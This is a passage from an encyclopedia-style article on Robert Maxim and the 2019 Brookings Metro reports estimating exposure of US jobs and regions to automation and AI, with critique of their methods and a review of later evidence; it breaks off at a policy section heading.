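# Robert Maxim's research on automation, AI and regional economies at Brookings Metro

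## Maxim's career and the question his AI research addressed

Robert Maxim is an American policy researcher and a citizen of the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe, a Native American people in Massachusetts. He is a fellow at Brookings Metro, the programme of the Brookings Institution in Washington that studies US cities and regions. According to his Brookings staff profile, he leads work there on the economies of Tribal nations, the Native American peoples that US law recognizes as having their own governments.

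Before that he worked on automation. In January 2019, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019) found that machines were most likely to take over the tasks of low-paid workers in routine jobs. Ten months later, *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) looked at AI separately and found that well-paid, well-educated workers were the most exposed, nearly the reverse of the earlier finding.

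Maxim was a research associate when he wrote both. He later became a senior research associate and then a fellow. He was a fellow by November 2024, when he appeared in Native News Online's *Native Bidaské with Robert Maxim on the Recently Released Brookings Report* to discuss a Brookings report on federal Indian boarding schools. Brookings' *Experts and Staff* still listed him as a fellow in August 2026. His subject has changed, but he has remained interested in struggling places. In April 2025 he lectured at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, on what other regions could learn from Tribal communities (UNLV's *Investing in “Left Behind” Places*, 2025).

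His current Brookings profile does not give his education or earlier jobs. Judging by the name and subject, he very probably came from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank based in New York, where a Robert Maxim was research associate for competitiveness and foreign policy until some time before 2016. In *No Helping Hand*, Maxim (2016) examined federal help for people who lose their jobs and criticised the fact that it depends on the cause. Workers who could show that foreign competition had cost them their jobs qualified for up to two years of training and 78 extra weeks of income support. Workers replaced by machines could use only the general programmes, in which 1 to 5 percent of participants received any training. About 55,000 people took part in the trade scheme in 2015, when more than 7.9 million were unemployed. Maxim saw no economic sense in the distinction, and the January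 2019 report contains a proposal to remove it.

### The programme and the team

Brookings Metro, called the Metropolitan Policy Program in 2019, writes for the local officials, business groups and civic organisations that run metropolitan areas. That readership helps explain the two reports, because a national estimate of automation is of little use to a mayor, who needs to know about the jobs in one city.

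The programme's donors for the two reports included Bank of America, the Arconic Foundation and Microsoft. Microsoft sells some of the technology the reports discuss, but Brookings' stated policy is that the authors alone are responsible for their conclusions.

Mark Muro was the senior member of the team. An older biography, the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Mark Muro*, lists him as senior fellow and policy director of the programme, with a bachelor's degree from Harvard, a master's in American studies from Berkeley, and a long record of publications on manufacturing, innovation and regional development. Neither report includes a biography of the third author, Jacob Whiton.

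The three did not record how they divided the work. Muro is listed first on both reports and was the guest on two Brookings podcast episodes about them, one on the January findings (Brookings, 2019) and one that December on the November findings (Brookings, 2019). Maxim is listed second on the January report and last on the November one. He was first author, ahead of Muro, of a follow-up article on what government should do, *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force* (Maxim and Muro, 2019). Together with the paper on retraining, this suggests he may have had a larger role in the policy side of the work, although the order of names is weak evidence.

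The team's contribution is easier to identify than each member's, because outside researchers scored the occupations for both reports. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, supplied the January scores, and Michael Webb, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, supplied the November ones. The January report also contains a history of computers and jobs since 1980. The economists David Autor and David Dorn lent their data files for it, and Ian Hathaway, an outside contributor, advised on the analysis. Muro, Maxim and Whiton combined the scores with counts of who works in each occupation and where. They could then use a national score for cooks or welders to calculate figures for Toledo or for workers under 25, though any errors in the scores also affected those figures.

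### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Both sets of scores are based on the task model, which Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane put forward in the early 2000s. Economists had struggled to measure automation. They tended to sort workers by skill and, lacking better data, to infer skill from education or pay. But as Muro and colleagues point out, a fast-food cashier and a groundskeeper may both have finished high school and earn about the same, yet their work has almost nothing in common. Autor, Levy and Murnane instead looked at what people do at work, treating each job as a bundle of tasks. Their model distinguishes these tasks from skills, which workers can take with them to another job.

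In one morning, a bank teller may count out cash, take deposits, explain why a payment bounced, calm a customer who thinks the bank has robbed him, and notice that another could use a loan. A cash machine can do the first two tasks, which economists call routine because they are repetitive and an engineer can write down the rules for them in advance. The bank still needs the teller for the others, which depend on judgement and dealing with people. The line between the two kinds of work moves as technology improves, but machines rarely take over every task in an occupation.

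The standard illustration of why this matters is the effect of the cash machine on bank tellers. Tellers spent less time on each simple transaction. Meanwhile, banks developed new consumer services and opened more branches to sell them, and the number of tellers rose. The tasks the machine could not do became a larger part of the job, and more valuable, because tellers now spent their time on advice and sales instead of counting notes.

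Demand can have the same effect without any new services. Muro and colleagues borrow an example from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. In the 1800s, mechanical looms did much of the weaver's work, and the price of cloth fell so far that households bought many more clothes and the mills needed more weavers than before.

Suppose machines take over a share *a* of an occupation's working time, and the remaining tasks take as long as before. Each unit of output then needs only 1 − *a* of the old labour, so demand has to grow enough to raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) for employment to hold steady. If *a* is 25 percent, output has to rise by a third. If *a* is 70 percent, the threshold Muro and colleagues set in January for "high" exposure, output has to more than triple.

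Whether customers will buy that much more depends on how strongly they respond to lower prices. In the simplest case, wages are the only cost, the machines are free and firms pass on the whole saving. Employment then rises if each 1 percent cut in price increases sales by more than 1 percent, and falls if it increases them by less. Cloth sales responded that strongly while most people owned few clothes, but such a response is much less likely once people own plenty. Muro and colleagues add that automation does not always create jobs in the industry it enters, or keep creating them indefinitely.

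Pay is a separate question, on which they follow Autor. Suppose that a new technology makes doctors and street food vendors more productive by the same amount. Becoming a doctor takes many years of training and a licence, so few newcomers can enter the field and drive pay back down. Almost anyone can start selling food, so vendors may see little of the benefit, even if their numbers grow.

Automation can also create jobs elsewhere in the economy, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things (the January report's example is yoga classes). Some of this work is entirely new. Occupations with new job titles accounted for half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. But this doesn't guarantee work for people whose jobs have gone, since the new jobs may need other skills or be in another city. A factory town can lose jobs permanently even when the economy gains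 them overall.

Exposure figures are therefore very different from unemployment forecasts. In January, exposure meant the share of an occupation's current tasks that demonstrated technology could do. Muro and colleagues called their estimates an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", because firms adopt technology slowly and often never adopt it. McKinsey itself estimated that the United States had reached only 18 percent of its "digital potential". In November, exposure was defined more loosely, and a high score meant that AI could be expected to have some effect on an occupation, good or bad.

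Muro and colleagues did not always keep to that neutral definition. Right after giving it, they cited a projection from Webb's modelling that AI would harm highly skilled occupations much as robots and software had harmed exposed, less skilled ones. In the follow-up article, Maxim and Muro wrote of 36 million highly exposed people who "could suffer displacement as a result". The word "could" makes the sentence defensible, but a newspaper reader could reasonably take 36 million as the number of jobs at stake, which is the reading the January report warns against.

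### What economists disputed around 2018

When the reports came out, researchers disagreed about how many jobs were at risk of automation. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated, in *The Future of Employment*, that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Three years later a team writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the share at about 9 percent across 21 of its members. Much of the gap arose because Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while the OECD team used surveys of what individual workers did. The surveys showed that people in occupations rated as high-risk spent much of their time on tasks that machines could not do.

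Some of the historical evidence also supported the optimists. Between 1980 and 2016, while computers spread into nearly every office, the US economy added 54 million jobs, and the number of jobs for every hundred people over 16 rose from 55 to 57. This is good evidence that computers don't destroy work wholesale, but weaker evidence that they did no damage, because women were also moving into paid work in large numbers and these figures can't be used to separate the two effects.

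By 2018 there was less disagreement about who would lose. Matias Cortes, an economist at York University in Toronto who was not involved in the Brookings work, described "clear winners and losers" in the Sentinel-Tribune's *Robots aren't replacing everyone*. He said the losers in the recent past had been men with little education who worked in factory and other blue-collar jobs, and women with a mid-level education who worked in clerical jobs. Many studies projected that this pattern would continue, with the heaviest losses among the people least able to bear them.

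Less was known about where they lived. The best-known estimates were national, though several groups, including *Governing* magazine and the National League of Cities, had tried to break them down to the local level. The Brookings team could draw a more detailed map because it had scores for about 800 occupations and employment data down to the county.

Research on automation was weakest on AI. Most researchers had grouped robots, ordinary software and AI together as automation, and had asked experts which jobs it could do. That is reasonable for welding robots, which have been used for years. But few firms had adopted machine learning, the branch of AI that mattered most by then, and the experts had little experience to go on. Machine learning finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to make predictions. It doesn't need people to write down the rules first, so there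 was no strong reason to expect it to be limited to routine work, as earlier machines mostly were. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, two of the scholars who had tried hardest to rate jobs by their suitability for machine learning, conceded that there was "no widely shared agreement on the tasks where machine learning systems excel". In January the Brookings team still relied on expert ratings that grouped AI with other technologies. In November it used Webb's scores, which he had built by comparing the text of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks.

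## Automation estimated from expert ratings of tasks

In the January 2019 report, Muro and colleagues first examined how American jobs changed between 1980 and 2016, as computers spread. They then estimated the share of work done in 2016 that machines could take over. The two analyses use different measures of which jobs are automatable, so the forecast does not simply extend the earlier trend.

### The computer era, 1980 to 2016

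For the historical part, the team followed Autor and Dorn in using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an old Labor Department catalogue of what people do in each job, to sort occupations by their main kind of task. Routine occupations include factory and clerical work. Manual occupations, such as driving or waiting tables, depend on dexterity and dealing with people, while abstract ones, such as management, depend on problem-solving and persuasion. Occupational codes and local boundaries had changed since 1980, so the team regrouped the census records into 330 occupations and 722 commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) that stayed the same throughout.

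Employment grew by 54 million jobs over the period. Both employment and pay grew least in occupations that had been in the middle of the wage range in 1980, such as production helpers and clerks. Routine work was also most common in these middle-wage occupations.

In Detroit, 37.7 percent of jobs were routine in 1980. New York, San Francisco and Washington had similar shares, largely because many people there did clerical work. In those three cities, and in manufacturing centres such as Pittsburgh, the share of workers without a college education who had low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning, food service or home care, had risen more than 12 percentage points by 2016. In Las Vegas and Raleigh, where fewer jobs had been routine, it rose about 4 points. Most of these workers still had jobs, but the jobs often paid less than the factory and office work had.

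Muro and colleagues write that technology "drove" this change, which is more than their data can show. As they acknowledge, routine jobs are also the easiest to move abroad. A town full of factories in 1980 was exposed both to robots and to cheap imports, and comparing towns by their share of routine jobs can't separate their effects. They also cite, in a note, Bessen's finding that the link between computer use and routine work had weakened over the previous two decades.

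### From a national rating to a local average

For the forecast, the team used McKinsey's occupation scores from the firm's 2017 study *A Future That Works*. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a later McKinsey report, describes how the firm makes such estimates. Analysts break about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities. For a shop assistant, these might include greeting customers, answering questions and taking payment. The analysts decide which human capabilities each activity requires, and at what level, then compare these requirements with what existing technology can do, even if only in a laboratory.

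An occupation's rating is the share of its work that passes this test. The highest-scoring activities in 2017 were doing physical work in predictable surroundings, and collecting and processing data. Together they made up 51 percent of activities in the US economy, according to Robotics 24/7's *Harnessing Automation for a Future That Works*.

The local job counts came from EMSI, a company that sells labour-market data. Muro and colleagues calculated the average automation potential of each place as

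*A* = *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*a*ₙ

where *a*₁ is McKinsey's rating of occupation 1, *s*₁ is the share of local workers who have that occupation, and so on through all *n* occupations. This is an employment-weighted average, in which an occupation with many workers counts for more than one with few.

Suppose 30 percent of a town's workers have jobs rated at 80 percent, 50 percent have jobs rated at 45 percent, and 20 percent have jobs rated at 15 percent. The town's average rating is 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 + 0.2 × 15 = 49.5 percent. The team also reported the share of jobs with "high" exposure, meaning a rating of at least 70 percent. In this town, that share is 30 percent.

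A change in ratings can move the share of highly exposed jobs far more than the average. If McKinsey had rated the town's most exposed jobs 69 instead of 80, the average would have fallen only to 46.2 percent, but the share of highly exposed jobs would have fallen from 30 percent to zero. The two figures can also rank real places differently. Bakersfield, California, had a higher average than Chicago (46.9 percent against 45.3) but a smaller share of highly exposed jobs (23.2 percent against 25.6).

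### Which workers and places were most exposed

For the country as a whole, the average was 46 percent. About 25 percent of jobs, or 36 million, had high exposure. Another 36 percent (52 million) had medium exposure, with ratings between 30 and 70 percent, and 39 percent (57 million) had low exposure. The ratings of individual occupations varied enormously:

| Occupation | Average pay | Automation potential |
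|---|---|---|
| Packaging machine operators | $31,000 | 100% |
| Food preparation workers | $23,000 | 91% |
| Payroll clerks | $44,000 | 87% |
| Retail salespeople | $27,000 | 47% |
| Computer programmers | $85,000 | 38% |
| Registered nurses | $72,000 | 29% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | $24,000 | 18% |
| Home health aides | $24,000 | 11% |
| Software developers (applications) | $105,000 | 8% |

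On average, automation potential fell steadily as pay rose, but jobs with similar pay could differ widely. Food preparation workers and cleaners earned almost the same, yet their ratings were 91 and 18 percent, presumably because a kitchen is more predictable than the many different rooms a cleaner works in. Jobs that required a bachelor's degree had an average potential of 24 percent, against 55 percent for the rest. The gap was smaller when the team grouped workers by the education they actually had (29 percent against 49), probably in part because many graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree.

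The main difference from the computer era was in low-paid work. After 1980, low-paid services had employed many people who could no longer find factory or office work. Now hotels and restaurants had the highest average automation potential of any industry, at 73 percent, compared with 59 percent in manufacturing. If machines took over that work, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

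In November, Muro and colleagues wrote that the January result was not an outlier, citing similar findings from Oxford, the OECD and the African American Mayors Association. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because studies that depend on similar expert judgements are likely to share the same mistakes.

States differed little, ranging from 48.7 percent in Indiana to 42.4 percent in New York. Cities varied more. For the 100 largest metropolitan areas, the text gives a range from 50 percent in Toledo to 39 percent in Washington, but the appendix lists 49.0 and 39.8 percent, a gap of about 9 points instead of 11. The figure was as high as 55 percent in small industrial cities such as Kokomo, Indiana.

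Muro and colleagues expected education to be "decisive" for large cities, and better-educated ones tended to have fewer highly exposed jobs, with large exceptions. In both McAllen, Texas, and Seattle, 23.2 percent of jobs were highly exposed, although only 18 percent of adults in McAllen had a bachelor's degree, compared with 42 percent in Seattle. Washington and New York both had a great deal of routine work in 1980 but were among the least exposed large cities by 2016. A high score therefore doesn't determine a city's future, although many of the less educated workers in those two cities ended up in low-paid services.

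Average automation potential differed between groups of workers because they do different jobs. It was 49 percent for the jobs held by workers aged 16 to 24, compared with 40 percent for those aged 25 to 54. The younger group made up about 9 percent of the workforce but more than 29 percent of workers in food preparation and serving. Many would have left those jobs within a few years anyway, so automation may harm them more by making first jobs scarce than by ending their careers.

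The average rating was 42.6 percent for men and 39.6 percent for women. Men do most of the factory, transport and construction work, while women hold 70 percent of office support jobs, which had an average rating of 60 percent. Hispanic workers averaged 47 percent and Black workers 44 percent, compared with 40 percent for white workers and 39 percent for Asian workers. The team calculated these group averages from a separate census survey, so they are not comparable with the national figure of 46 percent.

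### How far the estimates can be trusted

The figure of 36 million depends heavily on the threshold for "high" exposure. Muro and colleagues took their threshold of 70 percent from Frey and Osborne, as several other research teams had done, and they concede that it is mostly arbitrary. Frey and Osborne applied it to the probability that a whole occupation could be automated, while Muro and colleagues applied it to McKinsey's estimates of the share of an occupation's tasks that could be. There is no reason why the same number should mark a high value of both.

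Some of the team's statistical tests suggested that a cutoff between 75 and 85 percent would be more realistic, but another check found a natural break in the ratings just above 70 percent. The choice of cutoff matters a great deal, since only 7 million jobs had ratings above 90 percent. The averages for cities and states don't depend on the cutoff, so they are safer to use.

The ratings leave out the cost of the machines, which is one reason to treat them as an upper bound. The omission probably matters most in the jobs with the highest scores. A restaurant owner who can hire someone for $23,000 a year has less reason to buy a robot than a manufacturer who pays twice that. Hotels and restaurants had the highest automation potential of any industry, but their output per worker fell by 0.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2016, while output per worker in manufacturing rose by 2.9 percent a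 year.

The estimates also leave out new jobs. If a warehouse company used robots to cut its prices after 2016 and then hired a thousand technicians, the town's score would not reflect those jobs because it was based on 2016 figures. Muro and colleagues recognised that they had therefore almost certainly understated the benefits of automation.

These estimates differ between places only because the mix of jobs differs, which is the most important limitation for a mayor. McKinsey rated each occupation once for the whole country, so a packer in San Jose and a packer in Toledo have the same score. Employers in San Jose may well automate sooner, because wages are higher there and technical help is easier to find. Muro and colleagues said they had no good data on such differences and left them out. Their maps are therefore a poor guide to where employers will replace people first, though they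 are a good guide to where the exposed occupations are.

### The 36 million jobs in the press

Some journalists turned the number of highly exposed jobs into a forecast of job losses. The most extreme example was DeNisco Rayome's (2019) headline, *Robots will kill 36M American jobs by 2030*, although the article itself described the jobs as "highly susceptible to automation". In Fortune, Sherman (2019) called the technology "a big threat" to 36 million people in *A.I. and Automation Will Hit Low-Skill Jobs and Trump Swing States Hardest*, which is closer to the report but still suggests that exposure is always bad for the worker. CityLab (2019) kept the report's mixed message, saying that the new wave of automation might not be as bleak overall as some feared but would probably hit certain people and places much harder than others.

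The headline is wrong even if the ratings are accurate. A person would still do almost a third of the work in a job rated 70 percent, and only about 740,000 people had jobs in which machines could do everything. In their summary, Muro and colleagues placed the high exposure "in the coming decades". They did not forecast that employers would automate all 36 million jobs by 2030.

Still, the authors bear some of the blame. They said that their figures showed "what is possible—not what is likely", but in the policy chapter they described a quarter of workers as "projected to see 70 percent of the task content of their jobs disappear". Their dates were also inconsistent, with 2030 for some figures, "2030 or 2040" for others, and "the next two to three decades" elsewhere. Brookings' own short article on the findings had a much calmer headline, *Automation won't bring an apocalypse*.

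### McKinsey's timeline then and now

Muro and colleagues referred readers to McKinsey's timeline instead of making their own. As they summarised it, machines would reach their full technical potential between 2040 and 2050, while adoption by employers would start to pick up by 2045 and be complete no earlier than 2065. The team found this encouraging because the country could prepare over generations. Schools and colleges could train young people from the start for the jobs with the lowest ratings.

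In 2023, after the arrival of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code), McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimated that half of today's work activities would be automated between 2030 and 2060. The midpoint, 2045, was about a decade earlier than in McKinsey's previous estimates. The 2045 date isn't directly comparable with 2065, because it is for automating half of work activities rather than for full adoption.

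Estimates of what machines can do have also risen. Yee and colleagues calculated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours, or 65 percent on more optimistic assumptions, compared with the 46 percent of tasks in the January report. They still thought that adoption might take decades. In *Agents, robots, and us*, Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) assumed that employers in ten European countries would automate 15 to 25 percent of current work hours by 2030. Their scenarios extrapolate from how earlier technologies spread, so they are not evidence that this automation is happening. But they are hard to reconcile with adoption starting to accelerate only around 2045.

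The larger change is that high pay no longer offers much protection from automation. Yee and colleagues sort occupations by whether people, robots or software agents could do most of the work. The occupations best suited to software agents, which include lawyers, accountants and software developers, employ 30 percent of US workers and pay an average of $70,000. Those in which people would still do most of the work pay almost the same, $71,000. Low-paid physical jobs, such as stocking shelves and cooking, remain highly automatable in theory.

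This undermines the training advice more than the new dates do. A student who had used the 2019 ratings to choose a safe career might well have picked software development, which was rated 8 percent. Muro and colleagues had briefly warned that AI could begin to affect better-paid, nonroutine work, citing an unfinished manuscript by Webb, who later supplied their November scores.

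## AI exposure estimated from patent texts

By November 2019, Muro and colleagues believed that earlier studies, including their own, mostly described the effects of robots and ordinary software, because those were the technologies the experts knew. Robotics had an industry federation and standard definitions, and the US national accounts recorded software investment in detail. AI had little of this, and half of all AI patents were less than five years old.

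Webb's method uses patent text instead of expert ratings. Patents describe what inventors want machines to do, and since applicants pay substantial fees to file them, they give some idea of what companies expect to be worth selling. If the same phrases appear in AI patents and a job's description, AI may soon be relevant to that job.

### From patent titles to a score

Webb began with 16,400 patents whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "neural network". An algorithm extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from the titles, reducing "Method for diagnosing diseases", for example, to *diagnose, disease*. He then counted how often each pair appeared.

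The most common verbs were *recognize*, *predict*, *detect*, *identify*, *determine*, *control*, *generate* and *classify*. *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, a Brookings commentary on the method, connects many of them with perception (recognising a face), control (regulating traffic) or prediction (estimating a patient's prognosis). It links AI to well-paid work through prediction, because managers and analysts spend much of their time judging what is likely to happen.

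Webb processed the job descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupational tasks, in the same way. One of a doctor's tasks, "Interpret tests to diagnose patients' condition", gives *interpret, test* and *diagnose, condition*. "Condition" and "disease" are different words, so the method needs a rule for which nouns are close enough to match. The Brookings report doesn't explain the rule, although it could affect every score.

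The report's most detailed example is an agricultural technician who uses mapping technology to plan where to take soil samples and then tests them for nutrients such as nitrogen. From O*NET's one-sentence description of this task, the algorithm extracts the verb-object pairs *develop, grid*; *identify, site*; and *test, characteristic*. Webb measured how much these pairs, and those from the technician's other tasks, overlapped with the AI patents. He then combined the results, giving more weight to tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job.

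The last step is to standardize the scores. In a made-up example, soil sampling has 60 percent of the weight in the technician's job and an overlap of 10, while the other tasks have an overlap of 2. The raw score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If the average occupation scores 4 and the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) is 2, the standardized score is (6.8 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1.4. The technician's exposure is well above average, but the score doesn't measure what share of the work AI could do.

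Muro and colleagues liked the method because it let them rely "fully on statistical associations" instead of expert forecasts, though Webb still had to choose which patents counted as AI. A bigger problem is that a patent title describes what an invention is for, not whether it works well or whether it would help workers or replace them. The method also misses systems that companies keep secret or publish without a patent.

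### Which jobs and places scored highest

Of the 769 occupations Webb analysed, 740 had at least one match with the AI patents, though a single shared phrase was enough to count as a match. Among the occupations in the report's main table, market research analysts had the highest exposure score (3.03), followed by sales managers (2.77) and computer programmers (1.96), while restaurant cooks had the lowest (−1.37). Exposure peaked around the 90th percentile of wages and then fell, so the highest-paid people, such as chief executives, appeared somewhat protected.

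Some occupations outside offices also scored high. Farming, fishing and forestry had the highest average (1.48) of 22 broad occupational groups, and factory production (0.84) scored above business and finance (0.64). Legal occupations averaged only 0.14, although Muro and colleagues single out legal professionals in their introduction as getting "no free pass".

The team put 18 percent of jobs (25 million) in the high-exposure tier, 34 percent (48 million) in the medium tier and 48 percent (67 million) in the low tier. They described the coming disruption as "relatively confined", but the tiers can't support that conclusion. The team divided Webb's ranking of occupations at the same positions where ratings of 30 and 70 percent fell in McKinsey's ranking, which fixed the share of occupations in each tier in advance. The tiers would have been the same even if every occupation had overlapped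 ten times as much with AI patents.

San Jose, in Silicon Valley, ranked first among the 100 largest metropolitan areas with an average score of 0.20, just ahead of Bakersfield, a centre of farming and logistics, at 0.19. Muro and colleagues concluded that AI would most affect manufacturing centres and bigger, high-tech cities. The evidence for the high-tech cities is mixed. Seattle scored 0.10, but Boston (0.01), Austin (−0.03) and New York (−0.05) all scored below Toledo (0.03), which had been the most exposed large city in January. Elkhart, Indiana, a small manufacturing area, had the highest score of any metropolitan area, at 0.43.

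### Are graduates "five times as exposed"?

Muro and colleagues wrote in the report's online summary that people with bachelor's degrees would be "more than five times as exposed" to AI as people with only a high school education. They appear to have divided the first group's average score, 0.21, by the second group's, 0.04, which gives 5.25.

This ratio is meaningless because zero on Webb's scale means average exposure, not zero exposure. Temperature ratios have the same problem. 10°C looks twice as warm as 5°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 41 degrees. Adding 1 to every one of Webb's scores would leave the differences between jobs unchanged but lower the ratio to 1.21 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.16.

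Dividing other groups' average exposure scores gives absurd results. Men averaged 0.22 and women −0.06, so the ratio would make men minus 3.7 times as exposed as women. People who had not finished high school averaged 0.00, so a ratio of any group's score to theirs would require dividing by zero.

The gap between graduates and high school leavers is 0.17 standard deviations, which is small next to the 4.4 between market research analysts and restaurant cooks, and smaller than the 0.28 between men and women. The education gap is probably so small because many people without degrees work in factories, on farms or in construction, where scores were also above average. The report's subtitle, "Better-paid, better-educated workers face the most exposure", is therefore right about the direction of the difference, but exposure depends far more on a person's occupation than on whether they have a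 degree.

The summary explains that the scores are relative to the average job, not percentages of tasks. Few readers would have realised that this made the multiples on the same page invalid. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, repeated the claim that workers with graduate or professional degrees would be "almost four times as exposed", which comes from dividing a score of 0.15 by one of 0.04.

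### The two 2019 reports compared

The January figures below are percentages of tasks and the November figures are standardized scores, so only the order of the groups can be compared between the two columns.

| | January: automation potential | November: AI exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversed** | | |
| Pay | Highest in the lowest-paid jobs | Highest near the 90th wage percentile |
| Age | 16–24: 49%; 25–54: 40% | 16–24: −0.10; 25–54: 0.13 |
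| Race | Hispanic 47%, Black 44%, white 40%, Asian 39% | Hispanic 0.04, Black 0.02, white 0.10, Asian 0.19 |
| City and country | Higher in rural areas | Higher in large metropolitan areas |
| Nevada | Among the most exposed states | Second least exposed state |
| **Unchanged** | | |
| Sex | Men 42.6%, women 39.6% | Men 0.22, women −0.06 |
| Manufacturing | 59%, second of 20 industries | 0.61, third of 20 industries |
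| Indiana and Kentucky | 48.7% and 48.4%, the two highest states | 0.07 and 0.06, the two highest states |

Hotels and restaurants account for a good part of the reversal, because they went from the highest industry score to the lowest (−0.84). Muro and colleagues attribute Nevada's change to this industry, and it also helps explain the results for young and low-paid workers, many of whom prepare or serve food. Manufacturing scored high in both reports, which kept Indiana and Kentucky at the top. The two reports therefore gave much the same warning for Elkhart but opposite ones for Las Vegas.

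But the team had changed both the technology and the method, so their comparison can't show which change caused the reversal. Webb (2019) provides a better test in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, where he applied the text method to robots and software as well as AI. AI still overlapped more with highly skilled work than the other two did, which suggests that at least part of the reversal came from the change in technology.

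Webb also estimated that AI would narrow the pay gap between workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles but leave the top 1 percent unaffected. His estimate assumes that AI replaces labour in the long run, as he found earlier technologies had done. Muro and colleagues were more cautious, writing only that AI might not increase inequality the way earlier automation had.

### Exposure measures made for language models

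The patents Webb analyzed predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the language models that now write text and computer code. The verb *generate* was already common in the patents, but its typical objects were nouns such as images, ratings, warnings and recommendations. That may be why web developers scored −0.07, slightly below average and two standard deviations below computer programmers, who do similar work.

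*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) introduced a measure of exposure to language models. It counted a task as directly exposed if a model could at least halve the time the task took without lowering quality. A task counted half as much if the model would need extra software to achieve this. Human raters and GPT-4 each applied these rules to O*NET's descriptions of work.

They estimated that 19 percent of workers were in occupations where more than half of the tasks were exposed. As in the November report, exposure tended to rise with pay, and people with degrees were more exposed than people without formal qualifications. This is useful support for Webb's broad pattern because the two methods are so different. But jobs that depend on programming had especially high exposure, so the below-average score for web developers looks like a mistake, at least for later AI.

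The measure's human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they may have misjudged work they had never done. Webb avoided this problem by using patents.

The scores' error on office support is more serious than their error on web development, because office support employs so many people. In the November report, office support averaged −0.34, well below installation and repair work (0.46). The report's discussion was a better guide to these jobs. In it, Muro and colleagues wrote that AI was increasingly replacing office and phone workers, transcribers and customer service staff.

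Later work from Brookings Metro also treats such jobs as vulnerable. In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder, Briggs and colleagues (2024) found that more than 30 percent of workers are in occupations where generative AI could disrupt at least half of the tasks. Muro co-wrote the report, but Maxim did not. It used OpenAI data on more than 1,000 occupations and, like the 2019 study, found the effects concentrated in middle- and higher-paid professions.

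Molly Kinder, the lead author, told the news site Work Shift that debate about automation had focused on men in blue-collar jobs and overlooked greater risks to women in "lower-middle-class roles". Many of these roles are in office support, where most workers are women. The November report had suggested that women's work in education, health care support and personal care sheltered them from AI. That may still be true of care work, but it offers little reassurance to women in office jobs.

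Researchers have since begun to study who could cope with losing an exposed job. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre of which groups and places were most exposed and which were more likely to adapt. Webb's scores don't measure the ability to adapt, so a financial adviser and a farm worker could have the same score even if one could find new work within weeks and the other lived in a town with no other employer.

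### Employment since ChatGPT

Researchers need employment records to find out whether anyone has lost a job to AI, because even improved exposure scores can't show this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations mainly by the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, so their results do not test Webb's scores directly.

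They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Two 2025 studies they cite, by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, also found no widespread decline in AI-exposed jobs.

The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest, so employment in the exposed group fell about 19 percent relative to the others. A year earlier, that gap was 15 percent. It grew mostly because employers hired fewer young people, while the number leaving changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist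 their own work.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In 2019, Muro and colleagues had expected mid-career professionals to be "at the forefront of dealing with AI", because workers aged 25 to 54 had the highest average exposure of any age group. The two findings can both be true. The 2019 average for people aged 16 to 24 was low because many of them worked in restaurants and other places with little exposure. The payroll study examines exposed occupations, where young people are a minority but have fared worst. The low average therefore did not mean that AI posed little threat to graduates looking for a first office job.

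Customer service shows the same split by age. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that young workers' employment suffered in customer service and one other exposed occupation, while older workers' employment stayed fairly stable or continued to grow. Webb's method had given a below-average score to the office support group, which includes customer service representatives.

Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the gap for young workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they account for how sensitive each occupation is to rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked.

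Other doubts are harder to dismiss. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. It also shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. That could mean that something other than AI has hurt the job market for young graduates, but AI could also produce this result if language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college.

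## Policy proposals and research on regions and Tribal economies

Muro and colleagues ended the January 2019 report with a long chapter of policy advice, which Maxim and Muro condensed into an article the following month. Maxim and Muro did not want the government to slow automation. A country that held the technology back would also lose the jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere in the economy.

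The advice had five parts: keep the economy growing, train people throughout their careers, help those who lose their jobs, support people in low-paid work, and aid the places that automation affects most. The most developed proposal, for people who lose their jobs, returned to Maxim's 2016 complaint that federal help depended on why someone was out of work.

### The Universal Adjustment Benefit

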